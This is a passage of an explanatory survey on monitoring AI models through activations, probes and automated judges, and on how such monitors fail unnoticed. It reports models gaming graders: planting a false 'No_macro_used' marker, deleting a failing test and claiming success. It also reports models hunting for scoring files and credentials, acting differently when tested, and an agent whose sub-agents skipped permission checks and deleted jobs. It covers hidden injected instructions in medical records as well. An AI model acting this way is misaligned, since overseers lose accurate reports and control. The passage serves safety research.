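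By design, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts even if nothing is wrong. If the researchers had tracked 50 features that fired independently, about 40% of normal transcripts would have triggered at least one. The later steps are therefore important for filtering out false alarms. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as a character in a story telling a lie. People then read the most worrying groups.

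In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. A monitor that read only the commands could also have caught this. In a less obvious episode, the task required deleting files, but a bug left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. The workaround looks sensible, but a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model considered it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes could teach a model to ignore restrictions.

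These cases show that the search can find real problems, but not how many it misses. Anthropic does not report what share of the flagged transcripts turned out to matter. The company sometimes fixed training problems that the search uncovered, but it never used the feature strengths as a training signal. This was probably wise, since a model could learn to suppress a feature while behaving the same way.

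### A false marker in a script

The clearest example of a motive missing from the written reasoning comes from a task that prohibited Mythos Preview from using macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway. At the top of its script it defined a variable, `No_macro_used=True`, that did nothing, and it wrote nothing about being graded.

Anthropic ran the verbalizer on the tokens of that line. It produced one description of the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and another of the line as a way to signal compliance to possible checkers. At other tokens, the descriptions contained speculation about what the grader would check. Taken at face value, these descriptions mean that the model added the line to fool an automated grader.

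However, a person reading the script could have guessed this, because a false statement with no function in the code has few innocent explanations. The verbalizer is a language model, so its descriptions may be the same guess, based on an activation that represented only the variable's name and the ban on macros. Related descriptions appeared at different tokens, which makes a single random invention less likely, but a verbalizer could produce the same error repeatedly. Anthropic also did not test whether any awareness of a grader affected what the model wrote. The activations probably represented a checker of some kind, but it is less certain that this is why the model added the line.

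In a second episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's output referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens. The sparse autoencoder's feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active during the deletion, but the autoencoder showed nothing about a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to learn the relevant feature. That is plausible, but the two tools' results agree only on the rule-breaking, not on the motive.

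### Unspoken awareness of being tested

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test results will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic therefore ran the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns and had a grader look for signs that the model represented the situation as an evaluation. The researchers had first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring.

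| Setting | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated safety audits | All turns (total not given) | 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unspoken, and 9.4% were ambiguous |
| The same audits | Separate conversations (total not given) | 28.7% showed unspoken awareness at some point |
| Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its coding tool | About 2,700 turns in 465 transcripts | 7 turns (0.3%) showed awareness, all unspoken |

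The rate per conversation is much higher than the rate per turn because a conversation counts if it has even one such turn. Seven cases in the coding transcripts are compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.1% to 0.5%, or a wider range if they came from only a few transcripts.

Signs of test awareness are nearly 30 times as common in the audits as in ordinary coding, which suggests that the verbalizer is detecting something about tests. But the audits involve more dramatic situations, and Anthropic notes that real high-stakes work might produce more false signs of awareness than routine coding. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

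Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests while keeping the tasks the same. Measured awareness fell or stayed level in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

They warn against reading such percentages as the probability that a model believes it is being tested. Their method flagged a transcript if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed awareness, so false alarms on single tokens add up. It can also miss obvious cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than as absolute rates.

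### Hidden instructions in medical records

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalized activations can reveal an attack that leaves the answer looking normal. They gave Gemma 3 27B hospital discharge letters and medical images, some containing hidden instructions. These instructions told the model either to leave out diagnoses and write a reassuring summary or to favour a particular drug. Each kind was disguised as either a style guide or a system instruction.

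After the model had answered, the researchers ran another forward pass over the full input and answer. They took the activation at every answer token from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used a publicly available verbalizer to describe each one in words. An LLM judge then read either the collected descriptions or the answer, with the same instructions for both. The judge never saw the input, so the hidden instruction could not influence it directly.

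The table gives the number of cases that the judge flagged out of 50 letters.

| Letter | From the descriptions | From the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Task: summarise the diagnoses** | | |
| No hidden instruction | 1 | 0 |
| Style guide | 49 | 2 |
| Forged system instruction | 45 | 1 |
| **Task: recommend a drug** | | |
| No hidden instruction | 1 | 2 |
| Style guide | 39 | 12 |
| Forged system instruction | 7 | 0 |

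Depending on the attack, the judge flagged 15 to 18 of the 19 attacked images from the descriptions and 4 to 10 from the answers.

The gap is large, but reading the answer alone is a weak comparison. A summary that omits a cancer looks fine to anyone who hasn't seen the letter, and two physicians who read the answers without the inputs also flagged almost none of the omissions. A judge that read both the letter and the summary could have noticed the missing diagnosis or the planted instruction, but Hauke and colleagues did not test one. They point out that the planted instruction could also mislead a judge that reads it, which is an advantage of withholding the input. The study shows that the activations contain information missing from the answer, but not that a full log would lack it.

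The method usually missed one attack, a forged instruction to recommend a drug. The attack worked in all 50 letters, but the judge caught only 7 of them. On a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, detection of the omission attacks was again nearly perfect. But for the forged drug instruction, the judge flagged 6 of 50 attacked letters and 6 of 50 clean ones, so it could not tell them apart.

False alarms could be a problem too. The best result in the table was 98% recall with one false alarm in 50 clean letters. Even at those rates, only about one alarm in 21 would be correct if one letter in 1,000 contained an attack. With so few clean letters, the true false positive rate could also be as high as roughly 10%.

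The verbalizer is about as large as the model it describes and generates a passage for every answer token. If each passage had 100 tokens, a 300-token answer would require 30,000 tokens of description. This might be practical for investigating suspicious cases, but hardly for monitoring all traffic.

### Named elements and readable rules

*GAVEL* (2026) tries to keep the description readable at a much lower cost. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, define 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxation. They train one small neural network to detect all 23 from the model's activations, then write rules that combine them. The rule for a tax scam is

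flag if *threaten* AND *taxation*

An alarm then comes with the elements that caused it and the tokens where they appeared. An organisation can also write a new rule from existing elements without retraining the detector.

To collect training data for an element, the researchers gave the model short example texts and told it to think about the concept while revising them. They recorded the outputs of the attention step at several layers, using about 300 examples per element.

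Requiring two elements together reduces false alarms, but the rule misses a case if the detector misses either one.

The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral 7B, an open model, with 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects for each kind. GAVEL had an average AUC of 0.99 and false positive rates of 0% to 2%. A classifier trained on the activations for each kind of misuse as a whole had an average AUC of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 7%. The model took 31.8 milliseconds per token, and GAVEL added about 0.2 milliseconds, an increase of less than 1%.

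These results may be better than a service would get in practice, because GPT-4.1 generated both the training examples and the test conversations. GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of conversations in UltraChat, a public set of general conversations, and 0.8% in another set of everyday dialogues. A service could not refuse 8.8% of harmless conversations, although it might send them to a second check.

Reading the rules reveals some likely causes of error. The phishing rule fires when the model creates content and the conversation involves personal information, which on a literal reading would include help with a CV. By default, a rule's elements can appear at any point in the conversation, so a threat in a short story and a later question about taxes could together trigger the tax rule. The rule for election propaganda is *create content* AND *electoral politics*, yet it flagged only 2% of the related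 harmless conversations. Either few of these asked for written content, or the detector's version of "create content" is narrower than the name. Readers can tell what a rule will flag only if each name matches what the detector has learned.

GAVEL and a GPT-4 judge performed about equally on plain misuse, but GAVEL did better when the harmful content was less obvious. When the researchers surrounded harmful content with harmless conversation, the judge's detection rate fell to 12% on one kind of misuse and 15% on another, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% on every kind.

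### Detecting invented names and dates

Activations may also help reveal unintended mistakes. Language models sometimes invent court cases, dates or references that can look just like real ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag such inventions token by token as the model writes.

In one study, researchers had models write long, detailed answers to factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the names, dates and other entities and labelled each one as supported or not. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict these labels from activations near the last layer.

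The labels cover whole phrases, but in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The researchers therefore combined two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) × (penalty for each token's score) + ω × (penalty for the highest score in each entity)

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The probe first learns from every token, then learns mainly to give a high score to at least one token in each invented entity and a low score to every token in a real one.

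On Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. At a false positive rate of 10%, the probe caught 65% of invented entities. A version that also put small trainable parts in the model raised the AUC to 0.90 and the share caught to 72%. These parts can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty for altering its output.

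In an answer with 50 entities, 5 of them invented, the better probe would flag about 3.6 invented entities and 4.5 real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production. When they used the probes' scores to decide when a model should decline to answer, meaningfully reducing inventions also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

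Some of the probe's apparent errors may come from the labels. A human annotator agreed with Claude's label on 84% of a sample of 50. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Better labels might improve the probe and would make its accuracy easier to judge.

### Whether the signal comes from the model or the text

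Obeso and colleagues fed one model's answers to a second model and applied the second model's probe. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than with a probe on the model that wrote the answers. Most of the signal therefore doesn't depend on information found only inside that model, and another model processing the same text can detect much of what is wrong with it.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the same problem for earlier verbalizers. It examines whether a verbalizer needs the target model's activations to answer the test questions, or could use the original input alone. On existing tests, the activations did not seem to add anything to the input. A verbalizer could therefore score well on these tests while giving a plausible but false account of the target model.

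The newer Anthropic verbalizers receive only an activation, not the input. But activations contain a lot of information about the input, so a verbalizer may recover the topic and guess the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on their accuracy tests. A fair test of a monitor that reads internals would therefore compare it with an equally capable monitor that reads the whole text.

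A model might not use information that is present in its activations. Hauke and colleagues gave Gemma 20 harmful medical requests, of which it refused 14 and fulfilled 6. In 11 of the 14 refusals, the descriptions showed concern about safety while the model was still processing the request. They showed no such concern for any of 20 harmless questions. But the concern also appeared for the requests that the model went on to fulfil. A monitor could therefore use this signal to identify harmful requests, but the signal does not mean that the model will refuse them.

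A description can also suggest the wrong motive. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions included references to deception, which could suggest that the model intended to deceive, but these appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and registered the conflict as it answered, without having planned to deceive. Tracing which features influenced the answer supported this conclusion.

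### Changing the activations to test a cause

To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers can change its representation and see whether the behaviour changes. In simplified form, they replace an activation a with

a′ = a + s × N × v

where v is the direction that represents a concept, N is the typical size of an activation and s is the strength of the change. A positive s amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

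Anthropic suppressed directions for test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, using s = −0.1, which was about the strongest suppression possible before the output degraded. Misaligned behaviour in the audits rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more often with misuse. Random directions of the same size, used as a control, had smaller or no clear effects. This is much better evidence than the verbalizer's descriptions alone that something in these directions affects behaviour.

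This result still doesn't prove that awareness of being tested is the cause. The researchers found the directions by contrasting prompts about tests with similar prompts that weren't about tests, and the difference might include some general caution. Suppressing caution would also make the model cooperate more with misuse. A comparison with random directions can't rule this out, but suppressing a direction for caution in situations unrelated to testing would help.

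Amplifying a feature can be as informative as suppressing it. In one episode, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had no permission to use, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, which by itself would suggest that the feature drove the behaviour. But amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness, so its effect depends on how strongly it is active.

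Other results would have been hard to predict from the labels. To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers cut transcripts just before the action and had the model continue them many times. Amplifying directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. Directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. A monitor that treated calm as a sign of safety would have rated the model as safer when it was more likely to act destructively.

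The verbalizer makes a more specific test possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a note in its instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbalizer's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation:

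change = R(edited description) − R(original description)

where R is the reconstructor. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. This is fairly strong evidence, because the edit said nothing about choosing an odd number. It changed only what the description said about the consequences, and the model's choice followed.

A similar experiment could test the explanation of the false macro marker. Researchers could stop the transcript before the model writes the marker, suppress the representation of a grader, and generate many continuations. If the marker became rarer while the model kept using macros, and random changes had no such effect, this would greatly strengthen the case that the model meant to fool a grader. If the marker stayed as common, the verbalizer was probably describing something that didn't affect whether the model wrote it.

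Some explanations can also be checked outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The verbalizer's output suggested that, well before replying, the model represented these users as native speakers of the other language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. This may be the best practical use of such tools, because the description only had to suggest where to look.

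### The privacy of stored activations

Activation logs are sensitive because the verbalizers that help investigators can also turn these lists of numbers back into information about the user. In one of the clean medical cases from Hauke and colleagues, the answer named a patient's kidney cancer and other conditions, and the verbalized activations described the same clinical content. A hospital that deleted the letter and the answer but kept the activations would still have a record of the patient's conditions.

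Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of activations can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it, and sometimes quote sentences from the context word for word. Each description is under 500 tokens, so a single one can't reproduce a long conversation, but a full log has an activation for every token. The researchers also trained a model to write out up to 50 tokens of the text that came before an activation. These results don't establish how much of a conversation someone could recover exactly, but they do show that replacing text with activations does not anonymise it.

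Reading a log this way requires a tool matched to the model, and such tools are public for some open models. For a closed model, the main risk probably comes from company insiders, or from someone who steals both the log and the model. Another risk is that a verbalizer could invent details, such as an illness that a patient doesn't have.

The safest rule is to protect activations at least as strictly as the conversation they came from, with the same limits on access and the same deletion date. This matters for companies like OpenAI that have agreed not to retain some customers' data, since an activation log could defeat the purpose of such an agreement even if it contains no text.

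A service could instead store the strengths of a few chosen features. These reveal less than full activations, but a high score for distress is still information about the user. The service could avoid a second sensitive copy by keeping only the text and recomputing the activations when investigators need them.

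## Monitors that stop working unnoticed: model updates and missing logs

Every detector described so far can stop working without producing an error message. After a developer changes the model, a probe still returns a score for every token, even if the scores no longer separate harmful from harmless text. If someone switches a classifier off, the lack of alerts looks the same as it would if nobody were misusing the service.

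Counting alarms would rarely reveal that a probe has gone stale in this way. In the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 exchanges, the probe raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If its recall fell from 90% to 45% and its false positive rate stayed at 1%, total alarms would drop from 10,089 to 10,044. A total this large varies by about 100 by chance, so a team that watched only the total would not notice that the probe was missing half of what it used to catch.

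### How developers change a model after training

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and developers usually store each one in 16 bits. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, by rounding each weight to one of a limited set of values. Developers use it to make a model smaller while keeping its answers nearly the same. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion weights needs about 3.5 GB of memory instead of 14 GB.

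Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour on purpose. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to do this. The developer freezes each large table of weights W and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

W′ = W + BC

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and C 16 rows and 4,096 columns. B and C together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. A service can keep the adapter separate and add its effect while the model runs, or merge it into W by computing W′ once. QLoRA saves more memory by quantizing W to 4 bits before training the adapter.

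### Testing frozen probes on updated models

Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. Duan used separate probes to detect harmful prompts, personal data and high-stakes situations, and a fourth kind, the refusal probe, to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe.

Each probe read one of six layers, and Duan trained five copies of it on different subsamples of the data. The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and privacy), merged versions of those three adapters, and a QLoRA adapter for safety. These choices give 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 combinations, or cells, but three kinds of quantization were available only for Qwen, which leaves 2,520.

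Duan measured each probe's AUC on the same test examples before and after the update, and counted a loss of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Large drops occurred in 1.9% of the quantized cells, about 43% of the LoRA cells and 54% of the QLoRA cells. The AUC ended below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable, in about one in seven of the fine-tuned cells and none of the quantized cells. Merged and separate adapters did almost the same damage, so the cause is the change in the weights, not how the service loads them.

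Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning can rearrange the activations. The study doesn't test this directly.

The percentages look more precise than they are. The five copies of each probe are very similar, and the merged adapters duplicate the separate ones, so the main results for fine-tuning come from four training runs per model. Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat every cell as independent. Still, the difference between quantization and fine-tuning is far too large to dismiss, and it appears in both models.

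The difference between LoRA and QLoRA is less certain. The QLoRA adapter was trained only on safety data, while the LoRA figure is an average over three kinds of data. Harmfulness probes degraded little after privacy training but much more after safety training, so the training data could explain some of the extra damage that Duan attributes to QLoRA.

The probe's target also mattered a lot. A third of the cells for each target were quantized and rarely had a large drop, so the overall rates understate the effect of fine-tuning. The last column, calculated from Duan's counts, leaves out the quantized cells and gives ranges where the published counts don't determine the exact figure.

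| Target of the probe | Median AUC before update | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at a 1% false positive rate | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% | 82% to 86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% | 50% to 54% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% | 31% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% | 8% to 12% |

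Fine-tuning caused a large drop in probe performance in more than four in five of the personal-data cells. Duan suggests that fine-tuning displaces a narrow detail, such as a phone number in otherwise ordinary text, more easily than a broad property such as harmfulness. One of the three LoRA adapters was trained to remove personal data, which probably changed the activations that these probes read. But safety training left the refusal probes largely intact, so the subject of the fine-tuning does not reliably predict which probes will fail.

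Duan also trained a model to predict the damage from facts available before the update, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. A developer who had time to recheck only 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops with this model's ranking than with simpler methods. That advantage nearly disappeared on a language model left out of the training data. The ranking could help a developer decide which probes to check first, but it doesn't justify skipping any.

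### Why AUC can hide the damage

The high-stakes probes' AUC fell by a median of only 0.014. But at a false positive rate of 1%, their recall fell by 0.117, so they missed about 12 more of every 100 high-stakes prompts. The personal-data probes' AUC fell six times as much, but their recall at the same false positive rate fell less.

This is possible because AUC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, while a live service can tolerate only the lowest rates. If recall fell by 0.117 at every false positive rate up to 5% and stayed the same above that, the AUC would fall by 0.05 × 0.117 ≈ 0.006. Rounded to two decimal places, the high-stakes probe's AUC would be 0.98 both before and after the update.

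The recall figures are noisier than the AUC figures because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples. A false positive rate of 1% allows only one false alarm in a set that small, so one or two unusual examples can determine the threshold.

A problem can also go undetected when researchers measure recall at a fixed false positive rate, because they normally calculate it with a new threshold for each version of the model, while a service that doesn't recheck its probe keeps the old one. Suppose fine-tuning lowers every logit from the probe by 2. The order of the scores stays the same, so neither the AUC nor the recall at a 1% false positive rate changes. But a harmful text whose logit was 3 (a score of 0.95) now has a logit of 1 (a score of 0.73), and a probe with a threshold of 0.9 no longer flags it.

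### Realigning activations without labels

The information that a stale probe needs is usually still in the activations. In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated model, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. But training a new probe requires labelled examples, so Duan also tested a repair that doesn't need any:

1. Collect a set of prompts. Nobody has to label them as harmful or harmless.
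2. Run each prompt through both the old model and the updated one, and save the activations from the layer that the probe reads. Prompt i gives an old activation aᵢ and a new one a′ᵢ.
3. Find the matrix T that best turns the new activations into the old ones. A standard way is to minimise Σᵢ ‖T a′ᵢ − aᵢ‖².
4. From then on, multiply each new activation by T and give the result to the original probe.

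In a made-up example, each activation is a pair of numbers, and the probe uses the first as its score. In the old model, a harmful prompt gives (2, 1) and a harmless one gives (−2, 1), so the probe can tell them apart. Fine-tuning then rotates the activations by 90 degrees, to (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Both prompts now score −1, so the probe can't distinguish them, though the second number still differs between them. Applying a matrix that rotates the activations back restores the original scores of 2 and −2.

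With a linear probe, the repair adds no computation while the model runs. If w is the probe's list of weights, then w · (T a′) = (Tᵀw) · a′, where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. The developer can calculate the adjusted weights Tᵀw once and use them in place of w.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe had not lost enough AUC to need repair, and realignment repaired the probe in all the other 111. The standard for repair was lenient. Realignment only had to recover half the lost AUC or bring the AUC back above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would have counted as repaired at 0.71.

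The probes recovered much more than this standard required. Personal-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUC, and the best realigned versions reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes also returned to about their original level. When Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of activations, realignment made the probes worse, so the benefit came from the correct pairing. But these results are all in AUC, so a repaired probe could still have lost recall at the low false positive rates that matter in a service.

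Realignment also requires a copy of the old model. The prompts used to fit the matrix should resemble the traffic the probe classifies, because a matrix fitted only to recipes and emails might not correct a change in how the model represents requests for malware.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and its models are far smaller than commercial ones. Its high-stakes examples came from synthetic templates, although excluding them slightly raises the rate of large drops after fine-tuning. The probes were also simpler than those in live systems, since each read a single token at one layer. In a small extra test, probes that read the model's reply lost more AUC than probes that read the prompt (0.082 against 0.030). This could matter for Anthropic and OpenAI, which both run probes during the reply. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model, but that solves the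 problem only if it treats every fine-tuned version as a new model.

(A probe can also lose accuracy because its inputs change while the model stays the same, as with the long prompts that defeated Google DeepMind's simpler probes.)

### Eleven months without flags at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it had run without a working biological-weapons filter on platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges, mostly in open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic considers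 many of the vendors' screening processes inadequate.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. There can be good reasons to turn off blocking, such as letting testers see how a model responds to dangerous requests. But without blocking, the log is the main remaining protection.

The gap began when the safeguards launched, so there was no sudden fall in the number of flags for anyone to notice. When Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, the gap was still open, and the company had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks other unknown problems of this kind are more likely.

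Anthropic still had the text of the conversations, so it could check them afterwards. According to The Next Web, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

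This is decent evidence against blatant misuse, but the scan could have missed subtler cases. It covered only the human side of each conversation, and Anthropic had built its exchange classifier because some harmful exchanges look harmless from one side. Misuse could also be hidden among the 378 red-teaming transcripts, since Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors. Staff read 30 of those transcripts and found nothing concerning. If the 30 were a random sample, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence.

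Anthropic argues that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains Anthropic's reasoning that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) disagrees in part, because an attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer. A patient attacker could also spread a project over many short conversations, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting to keep customers' data for 30 days.

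The same risk report describes an incident that left no adequate record. An Anthropic employee, whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic learned of this from the deletion itself. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

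A working monitor may still cover very little traffic. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitor read 0.2% of one category of internal tool-use traffic, and that this category included the cyber incidents behind the company's higher rating for misalignment risk. If the monitor picks requests independently at that rate, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one request from an episode of 100, and an 86% chance for an episode of 1,000. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

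### Maintenance checks for monitors

Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and doing lighter spot checks after quantization. The recheck should measure recall and the false positive rate at the threshold the service uses. Almost all live traffic is harmless, so the share that the probe flags is close to the false positive rate. Measuring recall requires labelled harmful examples. With 400 of them and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall of 12 points but not one of 2. If recall has fallen, the developer can try realignment, repeat the test and retrain the probe if necessary.

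Between updates, a service can send known harmful inputs through the live system and confirm that the monitor flags and records them. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the incidents, recommends doing this regularly. For example, a service could send 50 varied test prompts a day. A monitor with 90% recall should flag about 45 of them. If recall fell to 78%, it would flag about 39, and the decline would be clear after a few days.

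These inputs must go through every route to the model, with that route's normal settings. A test on Anthropic's public service would have revealed nothing about the contractor platforms. The same method works for other filters. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. Staff could have found the fault much sooner by planting a few documents that the filters should remove, then searching the filtered data for them.

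An alarm for missing records would probably have revealed the contractor gap within a day. The 133 million exchanges over eleven months average about 400,000 a day, which would produce about 200 flags a day at the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's latest published classifier design. Contractor traffic might differ from ordinary traffic, but even at a hundredth of that rate, there would be about 2 flags a day, and the chance of a week with none would be about e^(−14), or less than one in a million. The alarm would need an expected rate taken from other traffic, because the platforms had zero flags from the beginning and their own history would not have shown a drop.

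A more direct method is to record a score for every exchange, including the harmless ones, and compare the number of scores with the number of exchanges. At 4 bytes each, scores for all 133 million exchanges would take up only about 530 MB. The count of exchanges should come from the servers that run the model, since the monitoring team's own list might leave out a whole platform, as Anthropic's February assessment did. This comparison wouldn't detect a stale probe, so a service also needs the test inputs.

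Blocking and recording should also have separate switches. If Anthropic's internal setting had turned off only the blocking, the classifier could have kept flagging exchanges for people to review. A service could also require a second person's approval to turn off recording, and make any exemption expire automatically. With a 30-day limit, someone would have had to renew the contractor exemption about ten times during those eleven months, and each renewal would have been a chance to notice the mistake.

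## How often automated judges of model output are wrong

A monitor that runs on every exchange and records every score can still be wrong. False positives are usually more serious in output verifiers that judge correctness, where they mean accepting a wrong answer, than in those that judge safety, where they mostly annoy the user.

### Expert checks of 270 safety verdicts

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label 1,440 model replies to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. The requests were in English and Hausa, a West African language. Two safety experts then annotated a random sample of 270 replies and agreed with Gemini on 234 (86.7%). Gemini had labeled 26 harmful replies as safe and 10 safe replies as unsafe.

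The paper gives a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. These appear to be the 26 misses and 10 false alarms divided by all 270 replies, not by the numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Said and Sani don't give those two totals, but they report that 94.4% of the judge's "unsafe" labels were right. With 10 false alarms, the judge must have correctly flagged between 167 and 170 replies, and the table uses 167.

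| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: harmful | 167 | 26 | 193 |
| Experts: harmless | 10 | 67 | 77 |

The judge therefore missed 26 of 193 harmful replies (13.5%) and flagged 10 of 77 harmless ones (13.0%). The other possible counts also give about 13% for both error rates. The sample is small, so the true rates could be roughly 9% to 19% for misses and 7% to 22% for false alarms.

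The reason for choosing 167 is that it also reproduces another published figure, a Cohen's kappa of 0.692. Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Said and Sani present 0.692 as the agreement between the two experts, but the table gives the same value for the agreement between the judge and the experts. The other possible counts give 0.686 to 0.690. The match may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the paper doesn't show how often the experts agreed with each other. That matters because some of the judge's 36 apparent errors may be cases on which experts would also disagree.

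The judge's "safe" labels were much less reliable than its "unsafe" ones. Experts considered 28% of the replies labeled "safe" to be harmful (26 of 93), but only 6% of those labeled "unsafe" to be harmless (10 of 177). This is mainly because 71% of the replies in the sample were harmful. In a live service, the "unsafe" labels would be the less reliable ones. If one reply in 100 were harmful, about 94% of this judge's "unsafe" labels would be wrong, by the precision formula given earlier.

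The judge also reported an average confidence of 0.99, although it disagreed with the experts on 13% of the sample. A cascade that escalated only this judge's low-confidence verdicts would probably miss most of the errors.

Said and Sani also had GPT-4o judge 150 of the replies. Both judges rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's replies as safe, but the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. Said and Sani interpret this gap as a bias towards the judge's own model family. That is plausible, but if the 150 replies were split evenly between the study's three models, the gap is four replies out of 50, which could easily be due to chance.

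Said and Sani's sample had 77 harmless replies, which is enough to find large problems but not to approve a judge for live traffic. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's false positive rate is below 0.1%, developers would need to test it on about 3,000 harmless replies and get no false alarms.

### Prompted judges and guard models

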